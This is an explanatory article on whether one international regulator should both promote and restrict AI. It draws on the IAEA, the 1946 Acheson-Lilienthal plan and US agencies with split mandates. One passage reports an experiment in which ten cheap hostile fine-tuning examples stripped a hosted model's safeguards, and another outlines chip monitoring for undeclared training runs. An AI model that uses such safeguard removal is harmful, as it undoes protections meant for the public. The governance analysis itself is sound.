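# Promoting and Restricting AI Under One International Regulator

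## What it means for an AI regulator to promote and restrict at once

An AI regulator with a dual mandate is a public body with a legal duty both to promote artificial intelligence and to control its dangers. Several proposals would give such a mandate to an international body. It would promote AI by helping countries develop and use it safely, and restrict AI by stopping or limiting work that is too dangerous or that nobody needs. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civil plants for military diversion (Afina and Lewis, 2023, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*). No international body has both duties over AI as of December 2026, and in November UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to set up a framework with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls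 for independent oversight of AI risks*).

The duties to promote and restrict AI are hard to combine because useful AI and harmful AI are mostly the same product. A chip, model or research result that helps a bank's security team also helps people trying to rob the bank, so a single decision to allow it or hold it back has both good and bad effects.

### Models, training and release

The technology in question is general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing software and answering scientific questions, whereas older systems did one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so a model that counts as one this year may no longer count in two years.

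A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each part of a network passes signals to the next. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those weights. Software feeds the model an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, the first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Shorter runs, called fine-tuning, then adapt the model to particular work.

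Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations every second would need about 3,000 years to do that many, so developers use enormous numbers of chips. Regulators are interested in training compute because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists.

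Deployment means making a finished system available for use, inside or outside the company. Usually the weights stay on computers that the developer controls and users send in requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, block some requests and close accounts. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it afterwards. The two arrangements differ less when a developer lets outside customers fine-tune a closed model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing under 20 US cents, were enough to undo the safeguards of a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers, though OpenAI could still have shut that customer out.

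### What a regulator does, and what an international one can do

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, broadly defines regulation as the use of rules, incentives and penalties to change behaviour. A regulator sets rules, grants licences (permission in advance, usually with conditions, for an activity that is otherwise forbidden), inspects licence holders to check that they meet the conditions, and imposes sanctions on those who do not. The Ministry for Regulation's *Regulation in New Zealand* also lists information, education and guidance among a regulator's functions, so even an ordinary regulator provides some help. Few regulators hold all these powers. Data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, show that many regulators authorise companies and enforce standards, but only a minority issue standards independently.

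A national regulator does these things to companies directly, backed by its country's courts and police. An international regulator has no police. It has only the powers its member states grant it, normally in a founding treaty, and it acts on companies through those states. If it decided a training run should not go ahead, a national authority would have to refuse the licence or send someone to the data centre. A state that never joined would have no obligations to it.

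The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the nearest existing body to such a regulator, shows how much the grant of powers matters. On paper, it has the enabling half of a dual mandate and very little of the restricting half. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), its purposes include making AI available to all and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", and its functions include matching supply and demand among members, building skills, and aligning technical standards and governance rules. None of the listed functions would let it license a model, inspect a data centre or fine a developer. Magliveras thinks it might one day produce binding rules, but its members would first have to adopt them, and any member may leave on a year's notice. The agreement needs three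 ratifications to enter into force, and China became the first of what were by then 38 founding members to approve it only on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a division of labour in which national governments write and enforce the binding rules and the UN supplies a place to coordinate.

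### One skill with two uses

Finding flaws in software is the clearest case of a capability that a regulator would want both to spread and to contain. Nearly all programs contain mistakes, and a few of those mistakes let an outsider crash the machine, steal its data or take it over. Someone looking for one reads the code, guesses where an unexpected input would make the program misbehave, and tries it. Building an exploit, a working input that triggers the flaw, helps confirm that the flaw is real. Defenders and attackers do the same work up to this point, after which defenders write a repair and attackers break in. A developer cannot easily train a model to help only defenders, because the difference lies in what people do with its answers.

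On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model showed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It had also found a flaw in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. By 2 June the partners had found more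 than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations.

Those are Anthropic's figures about its own product, though the software's maintainers have since repaired the flaws that the company described in detail. Attackers could also exploit the 10,000 known flaws until somebody repairs them. It is still uncertain whether AI will benefit attackers or defenders more overall, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

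Anthropic followed a private version of the dual mandate here, withholding the model from most people while spending money to get it to a few. Since October it has sorted qualifying security professionals into three tiers of access under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic decides who qualifies, and other developers with similar schemes choose differently. Biometric Update criticises such arrangements for lacking consistency and independent oversight.

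### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A company or public body that decides what to permit can err by approving something harmful or by refusing something that would have been safe and useful. With a model like Mythos Preview, it might give access to someone who uses the model to break into a hospital's records, or deny access to a volunteer who maintains a widely used program and would have found a security flaw in it before any attacker did.

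The hospital break-in has victims, a date and an official on record as having approved access. Refusing the volunteer leaves almost no trace. The flaw stays in the code, a later attack seems to be the attacker's fault alone, and nobody can prove that the volunteer would have prevented it. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, went unfixed for 27 years, and nobody was to blame. If Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone, the flaw might well still be there, and the decision would have looked harmless. Officials who answer for visible errors therefore have good reason to fear approvals more than refusals.

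The pattern has exceptions, since refusals draw attention when the people refused are organised. Companies and other bodies spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In the same article, Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn concedes that deliberately conservative settings at the launch of a later model, Fable 5, might turn away some legitimate security work. Even so, the work that refusals prevented is very hard to count. Some wrong approvals also stay hidden, particularly with open-weight models, which people can run where no one is monitoring.

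Fear of blame is a poor reason for a regulator to be cautious, but irreversibility is a better one. A regulator can reverse a refusal next year, although the delay is a loss, but it cannot reverse an open-weight release. This justifies a stricter standard for irreversible decisions. It does much less to justify one for access that a developer can quickly switch off. Unfortunately, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a regulator is cautious for this reason or because it fears blame.

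A refusal may also fail to prevent the harm it was meant to stop. Gomes argues that people who lose access to supervised AI move to unsupervised AI. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that evasion is common, but restriction may still reduce danger overall, since some would-be users give up and others get less than they wanted. Even so, a regulator that counts every refusal as a harm prevented will overestimate its success.

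Governments face the same difficulty when they decide whether to have a rule at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lead to useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves societies exposed.

### Three duties under one word

"Promote" can mean three quite different things, and an argument about dual mandates goes wrong quickly if the parties have different ones in mind.

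- **Promoting AI as such** means working for more of it: more models, more users, more investment. Adoption is the measure of success.
- **Promoting safe AI** means giving help only to development and use that meet safety conditions, for instance by paying for tests or supplying models that have passed them.
- **Not restricting more than needed** involves no help to anyone. It limits the regulator's own powers, so that each restriction needs a reason and goes no further than the reason does.

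Suppose the health ministry of a country with few advanced chips wants a model that reads X-rays. A body that promotes AI in general would supply the model and the computing power as soon as possible. A body that promotes safe AI would supply them once the model had passed tests on local patients, and might pay for the tests. A body that only restricts AI would leave the ministry free to buy or download whatever model it liked, which would be of little use if the ministry had neither money nor chips.

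For this reason, a regulator's promise not to block access to AI is unlikely to satisfy countries without an AI industry. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation worked on the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. She told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that some developing countries had asked whether talk of safety was a way to keep them from getting the technology. A regulator that merely refrained from blocking them would address half of that complaint.

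Restraint is still a real duty, and a regulator can breach it without being hostile to AI. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Even if the ban on foreign users was justified, cutting off American users did nothing to serve the directive's purpose. A regulator with a duty of restraint would have had to check beforehand whether Anthropic could suspend access for foreign nationals alone.

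Promotion conflicts most with restriction when a body promotes AI as such, because every refusal counts against its target. For a body that promotes safe AI, refusing a dangerous model is part of the job. It would still have to divide money and staff between promotion and restriction, and it would sometimes have to judge the safety of projects it had supported. The duty of restraint only rules out some means of promotion and adds no rival goal. A mandate to help countries develop and use AI safely is, read literally, a mandate to promote safe AI, but pressure to show results through more models and users could easily turn it into a mandate to promote AI as such.

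### The parts of such a regulator

Whether one body should both promote and restrict AI depends partly on the alternatives and partly on how older regulators have performed. Some of them came to serve the industry they oversaw instead of the public, which is called regulatory capture. Much of the evidence comes from the regimes for nuclear energy, medicines, narcotic drugs and ozone-depleting chemicals.

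If states created the body, its charter would have to rank the two aims for when they conflict. The body would apply that ranking through a proportionality test, under which a restriction must serve a proper aim, achieve it, be the mildest measure that would do so, and do more good than harm. Review thresholds, which are measurable lines such as an amount of training compute, would determine which work developers must report or submit for review, and above some of them a developer would need a licence. Limits on use could restrict certain AI work to what people need, with exemptions for classes such as medical AI. Safeguards, in the nuclear sense of inspection and accounting, would check that members use the technology only as they have declared. In return, members would expect benefit sharing, which means access to models, computing power, expertise or income from AI. States would also have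 to settle who votes, and the countries that build frontier models might not join.

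## The case for giving one international body both tasks

The argument for having one body both promote and control a technology dates from March 1946, when five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, completed *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Dean Acheson chaired the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal chaired the consultants. The United States had dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki seven months earlier, and the new United Nations had just set up a commission on atomic energy. The consultants had to consider both how to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy and how to promote its benefits, and they came to believe that no body could do the first well without also doing the second.

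### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had begun with, a treaty in which nations gave up atomic bombs and admitted international inspectors to check. Producing fuel for a power station and producing material for a bomb are mostly the same work, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to find out what its owners intended. Each nation would also know that its rivals were only a few steps from a weapon, and fear that a rival had a secret programme would be a strong reason to start its own.

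Inspection would also take a discouraging number of people. A diffusion plant separates uranium 235, the kind used in bombs, from ordinary uranium. Guarding one would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank as well as check the instruments and accounts. They would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

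*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the controllers develop atomic energy as well as police it, partly for staffing reasons. An inspection service needs excellent scientists, but few of them want to spend their careers looking for cheating. The report compares such a service to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, and a development body to the young airlines, which attracted good people because they were growing. The argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy, since nobody had yet run an atomic inspectorate.

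Scientists who developed the technology would also be better at catching cheats. Inspectors cannot look for a process they have never heard of, and a nation that discovered a faster way to build a bomb would hide it. So the controllers had to do their own research, even on atomic explosives, to know at least as much as anyone trying to evade them.

The consultants also worried that a monopoly over everything atomic "would be hard to live under", and that resentment among the people it restricted might in time weaken support for the security rules. They wanted the new body to reserve for itself only what security required, and to encourage everyone else to develop the rest.

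### Dangerous work for the Authority, safe work for nations

The consultants called this body the Atomic Development Authority and gave it a "dual purpose", to promote the beneficial use of atomic energy and to maintain security. Only the Authority would carry out dangerous activities, defined as those that helped solve any of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium 235, and building the weapon. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sorts the main activities roughly as follows.

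| Activity | Who would do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority only | Supplies the raw material for bombs |
| Separating uranium 235 or making plutonium | The Authority only | Produces the explosive material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Leads directly to weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | Cannot contribute to a bomb |
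| Running small research reactors | Nations, under licence | Involve too little material to matter |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Nations, under licence and with frequent visits | Diverted fuel would take two or three years to become a few bombs |

Denatured fuel contains a substance that makes it unsuitable for bombs but not for reactors, and the consultants thought that removing this substance would take a large engineering effort. The Authority would make the fuel and lease it to nations, so it could set the conditions of use.

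This division made cheating easier to detect. Under the consultants' plan, any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority was illegal, whatever its owner intended, whereas under a treaty that banned only bombs, a mine's legality would depend on what the ore was for.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that promotion and inspection would often take place on the same visit. The Authority's engineers would visit a licensed power station to advise the operators and could also check whether anyone had altered the reactor. Its researchers would have a similar double role when they visited national laboratories. The Authority could also design its own plants to be easy to audit, while a separate inspectorate would have to inspect plants as they had been built. It could even leave a deposit in the ground because nobody could keep proper accounts of the ore.

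The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to change. For example, someone might find a way to make bombs from denatured fuel. The consultants thought that only a body with its own research would know in time to reclassify the fuel. They left open how the Authority would take an activity back from nations that had already built an industry on it.

The Authority also could not defend its plants against the countries they stood in. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no lead over the others. The government would also need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, and everyone would know what it was doing.

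### How the plan failed and what the IAEA kept

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a version of the plan to the UN commission and added a demand that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. The original plan had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The commission approved Baruch's version on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

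According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, the Soviet government was unwilling to surrender its veto and objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), conclude that the plan looked to Moscow like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. These objections do not count against giving one body both tasks, but they show that a rival power may refuse to join such a body whatever benefits it offers.

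President Eisenhower proposed a milder agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The IAEA kept both aims but dropped international ownership, so countries run their own mines, enrichment plants and reactors. If the IAEA's board thinks a country is breaking an agreement, it can refer the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of security agreements by Akash Wasil and colleagues, explains that the IAEA cannot impose sanctions itself.

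This is close to the arrangement that the consultants thought hopeless, and it has worked better than they predicted. States voluntarily accept inspection in exchange for civilian nuclear technology, and the bargain has held for over five decades, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), although the states that cause most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections. It is unclear how much the promotional half of the bargain contributed to this success. The superpowers also wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and Boudreaux and colleagues think this shared interest made the 1968 non-proliferation treaty possible.

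### Proposals for AI

In a 2023 article, *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho compare the present with the politics around Eisenhower's speech, but warn that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. According to Hatz, they are among several scholars who think it inappropriate simply to copy any existing institution. On that view, an AI body could draw ideas from the IAEA without reproducing its design.

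Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models his proposed International AI Agency more closely on the IAEA. The agency would set safety standards for frontier models, monitor compliance, and promote research, access and benefit sharing. It would grow out of the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models. The institutes would first agree on how to test, and governments would then turn those methods into common standards at summits. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and inspectors would visit data centres only later. Members would get help with skills and computing power, and could join projects that use AI for public goods.

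National regulators would decide whether a training run could go ahead, and the agency would check that they all applied similar standards. The agency would not try to prevent frontier development. Some of the national regulation this plan relies on has since weakened. Belfield counted a US executive order among the regimes to harmonise, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Belfield proposes pairing the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced AI chips. This would give countries a strong reason to join. Gomes notes that the IAEA has no comparable power, since states apply export controls themselves, alone or in groups. An AI agency would likewise depend on the governments of chip-exporting countries to act on its findings.

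Belfield also proposes that a partnership of companies, the United States and its allies should carry out the frontier training runs. Belfield's agency would therefore inspect work done by others, unlike the inspectors in the 1946 consultants' plan, who would have belonged to the organisation that did the dangerous work. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* comes closer to the 1946 plan. It considers an international monopoly on advanced AI after finding problems with verified restrictions, including the lack of any clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

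### How the 1946 reasons apply to AI

The staffing argument is much weaker for AI. The Atomic Development Authority would have been the only lawful employer for anyone who wanted to separate uranium or make plutonium, and in 1946 governments already controlled most of the expertise. In frontier AI, private companies control most of it, perhaps five to ten of them by Belfield's count, and they can pay a good researcher far more than an international civil service could. A duty to promote AI would do little to attract frontier researchers if it meant training officials and supplying older models, which is not work they want to do. The agency could instead attract them by letting its testers examine unreleased models from several competing companies, which no company can offer, but that work belongs to the restricting half of the mandate.

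An agency could also gain expertise by testing models, without promoting AI. Even developers discover much of what a model can do only by testing it, so an agency that tested everybody's models might learn things that no single developer knew. It would learn other things from promotion, such as how hospitals and ministries use models and what goes wrong, but these would be of little help in finding a secret training run.

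Belfield suggests monitoring chips to detect undeclared runs. An auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the computation, which would protect companies' secrets. But the consultants wanted nearly the opposite, for inspectors to understand a plant as well as its operators did.

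The argument about support carries over best, at least for countries with no AI industry, which would gain models and computing power they could not build themselves. But the limits would fall mainly on the United States, China and their companies, which already have both. The agency could offer them confidence that their rivals were observing the same limits, which again comes from inspection. Withholding chips from non-members might keep some countries in, but a US rival asked to accept this alongside a US-led training project could easily see it as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch plan.

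The division between safe and dangerous work is the hardest part to apply to AI. The consultants called an activity safe if it was physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, whatever the operator wanted. A model that can only read X-rays might pass a similar test, but a general-purpose model could not. The nearest thing to denatured fuel is a model trained to refuse harmful requests. The consultants thought that purifying denatured fuel would take complex plants and scarce skills, whereas removing a model's safeguards cost almost nothing in the experiment that Gomes describes.

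One feature of the division does transfer well to AI. If every training run above a certain size needed permission, an inspector could treat any undeclared run as a violation without asking what the model was for.

Separate bodies could handle promotion and control, even where the two tasks depend on each other. One organisation could certify countries and another could supply the chips or models. Hatz reports that some scholars expect AI governance to emerge as a set of overlapping institutions. A single body could more easily make help conditional on its inspectors' findings, but it would have to judge projects it had supported.

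### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics think comparing AI to nuclear technology does harm. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* responds to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had held up the IAEA as a model. It objects that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz answers such critics by pointing out that scholars do much more with nuclear history than copy institutions. They also draw on it for concepts for analysing rivalry and examples of what not to do, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not help the case for building an IAEA for AI.

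Afina and Lewis object that AI is software. Nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* similarly argues that inspectors can count the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, but that AI capabilities have no countable equivalent.

Belfield replies that training a model requires physical resources, even though the trained model may be intangible. He writes that if trends continue, a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. The supply chain for AI chips is also more concentrated than the nuclear industry's. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list.

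This answers the objection for training but not for finished models. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, note that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training across many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

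People also agree less about the danger of AI than about the danger of nuclear weapons. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown the world what nuclear weapons could do. Wasil notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) that founding the IAEA required consensus on a credible and well-defined threat. Belfield thinks the major states already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and he expects tests to supply the missing evidence.

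Tests of Mythos Preview have made it hard to maintain that AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws is hypothetical, though they do not show that AI could threaten human survival. An agency would need agreement only on the dangers it was to regulate. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want governments to start building such an agency now, so that a handful of companies or powerful states do not determine the technology's future. Even agreement about danger may not be enough. The great powers all knew what had happened at Hiroshima and still could not agree on Baruch's plan.

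The IAEA also has a simpler limit to enforce. It tries to keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, and a bomb is easy to recognize. A general-purpose model has no single military use that clearly marks where an agency should stop helping. Defenders of the comparison can reply that most nuclear work is ambiguous too, and that an AI agency could confine itself to frontier models. That would leave fewer models to inspect, but the agency would still have to decide which uses of them were unacceptable. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, suggests making permitted and restricted systems technically easier to tell apart. Until someone does that, an AI agency would have to weigh risks much as a medicines regulator does. Afina and Lewis recommend learning from the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments.

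Finally, a close copy of the IAEA would also be weak at enforcement. Wasil gives the example of Iran, which ran a secret nuclear programme until whistleblowers revealed it. The IAEA found a violation and reported it to the Security Council, sanctions followed, and Iran accepted limits under a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew from the deal two years later. According to Wasil, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also depends on powerful states. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but the Security Council took no stronger measures because Russia, which has a veto there, supported Syria.

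Afina and Lewis oppose copying the IAEA but call its inspections "extraordinarily successful" except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They also credit the agency with helping to reverse violations in every case except North Korea, and "thus far in Iran", although Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites two years later. Wasil still values inspectors whom governments trust, because their findings give everyone reliable information in a crisis.

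The enforcement problem is a reason to expect less of an AI agency, but not to separate the two tasks. A body that only policed AI would depend on the same governments to act on its findings and would have no benefits of its own to withdraw from a country that broke the rules.

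## What happened to regulators that promoted the industries they policed

The consultants of 1946 thought that regulators would control a technology better if they also promoted it. Nobody tried this internationally in the form they proposed, but the United States gave both tasks to several of its own regulators, and later separated them for nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil. These agencies are the closest thing to a test of the dual mandate. But they all come from one country, whose government could reorganise an agency far more easily than the members of an international body could.

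### Why promotion tends to win

An agency can measure how well it promotes an industry by counting reactors licensed, flights added or acres leased. Its success at preventing accidents is harder to measure, because even a careless regulator may go years without one.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to concentrate on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

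The model is fairly simple for a worker with two tasks. Call them promotion and safety, and let

pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Here β is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ measure how well the worker has done at promotion and safety, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards per unit. Each measurement contains a random error. Workers dislike pay that depends on luck, so the employer has to compensate them for it. If the errors are independent, this costs

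½ r (α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

where r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the errors. "No accident this year" is a very noisy measure of safety work, so σ₂² is huge and the employer should set α₂ close to zero. But the worker has only so much attention, and any reward for promotion now draws it away from safety. The employer may therefore do best to pay a flat salary, even if promotion is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer with two workers should give one of them the easily measured tasks and the other the rest, with stronger rewards for the one whose work is easier to measure.

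*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applies the theory to US agencies, whose rewards are cruder than a payment for each licence issued. Congress can raise or cut an agency's budget, widen its jurisdiction, or summon its head to a hostile hearing. Biber expects agencies to neglect any goal that is hard to measure and gets in the way of one that is easy to measure. His main example is the US Forest Service, which both produced timber and set land aside as wilderness. As timber became more valuable, there was evidence that the Service was reopening protected areas to logging. Congress took over decisions about wilderness areas in 1964.

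According to Biber, this can happen even in an agency that shares Congress's aims and has no obligation to the industry. It need not happen if two tasks make each other easier, as the 1946 consultants expected.

Regulatory capture has different causes from the neglect that Biber describes. Inspectors depend on companies for information because companies know their own equipment best, and some inspectors hope to work for them later. Outsiders can't easily tell capture from neglect, because both produce a lenient regulator. Taking promotion away from the agency removes the competing goal, but inspectors will still need the companies' information.

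### Nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. According to Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017), critics increasingly alleged during the 1960s and early 1970s that the commission's rules would neither prevent a disaster nor limit the harm from one. Although no single accident forced a change, Congress separated the two jobs in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

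Splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission did not immediately produce a stricter regulator. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work. The NRC became much more demanding after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of its later strictness came from the split rather than the accident.

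In aviation, a single crash led Congress to change the regulator's mandate. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had suggested in February that the fast-growing airline should have to requalify for its certificate, yet senior officials vouched for its safety after the crash. That October, Congress changed the FAA's duty from encouraging "air commerce" to encouraging the "safety of air commerce".

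This was a change of wording more than of structure. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address public perceptions and expected no change in the FAA's organisation. They also kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and Biber still listed the FAA as an agency with both goals in 2009. Removing a promotional duty also did not give the FAA engineers who knew the aircraft as well as Boeing's did. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators criticised the FAA for relying on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work.

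Before 1982, two bodies in the Department of the Interior shared the work on offshore oil and coordinated it badly. One of them, the US Geological Survey, neglected royalty collection in favour of science. The department therefore put leasing, safety regulation and royalty collection into a single new agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS).

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) calls the spill entirely preventable and criticises both the Minerals Management Service (MMS) and BP, the company that leased the rig. About a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the MMS because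 of its "three distinct and conflicting missions". A separate office took over royalties in October 2010, and a year later the department divided the remaining work between a leasing bureau and a safety bureau.

That division lasted less than fifteen years. On 10 July 2026 Salazar's successor Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, leaving royalties in their own office. His order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cites the two bureaus' overlapping staff and duplicated management and computer systems. It keeps all existing safety regulations in force and attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to operational failures by companies. Against the merger, NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* cites an independent commission's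 finding that housing leasing and safety together created dangerous conflicts of interest.

Both accounts could be right, since a safety regulator exists to catch companies' failures. The department's promises about safety are harder to reconcile with another stated purpose of the merger, advancing the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have warned the merger could harm safety oversight. The new agency's director has a year to report on inspections, so nobody can yet say whether the investigators were right.

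### Whether the combined mandate was to blame

A list of disasters proves little about combined mandates, because agencies with a single task fail too and people rarely investigate an agency's structure when nothing has gone wrong. Carrigan (2012), in the doctoral thesis on which his book builds, also titled *Structured to Fail?*, therefore compared 144 US federal agencies. He used ratings of 1,062 government programmes that the White House budget office compiled between 2002 and 2008. From each rating he took only the score for how far the programme had met its goals, then averaged these scores for each agency, giving better-funded programmes more weight. Scores could run from 0 to 100.

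| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored on average about 9 points lower than all the other agencies, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was still about 9 points after Carrigan allowed for funding and for differences between government departments. In some tests he also allowed for agencies' politics, because the Bush administration's budget office had given markedly better ratings to agencies with a conservative reputation.

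The conventional view has some support, but the problem at mixed agencies looks more like confusion than capture by industry. Promotion did not come at the expense of regulation. These agencies averaged 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on everything else, which is no real difference. Their staff were also slightly less likely to strongly agree that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals (about 29%, against 32% elsewhere).

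However, the ratings could easily have missed the neglect that Biber describes. They recorded whether a programme had met its goals, and goals that are hard to measure are also hard to set. A regulator might meet its goal by carrying out every planned inspection, yet find very little. Only 11 of the agencies did nothing but regulate. Since Carrigan compared different agencies, he could not show that splitting any one of them would raise its score. Governments may well combine tasks where the work is hardest, which could itself explain lower scores.

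Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), traces much of the trouble to agencies whose programmes force them to take conflicting stances towards the same targets. The MMS sold leases to the same oil companies whose rigs it inspected. An international AI regulator, by contrast, would mainly restrict a few frontier developers and mainly help countries that have none, so its staff would less often have to support and restrain the same party. Some overlap would remain, because the models it supplied to those countries would probably come from the developers it was restricting.

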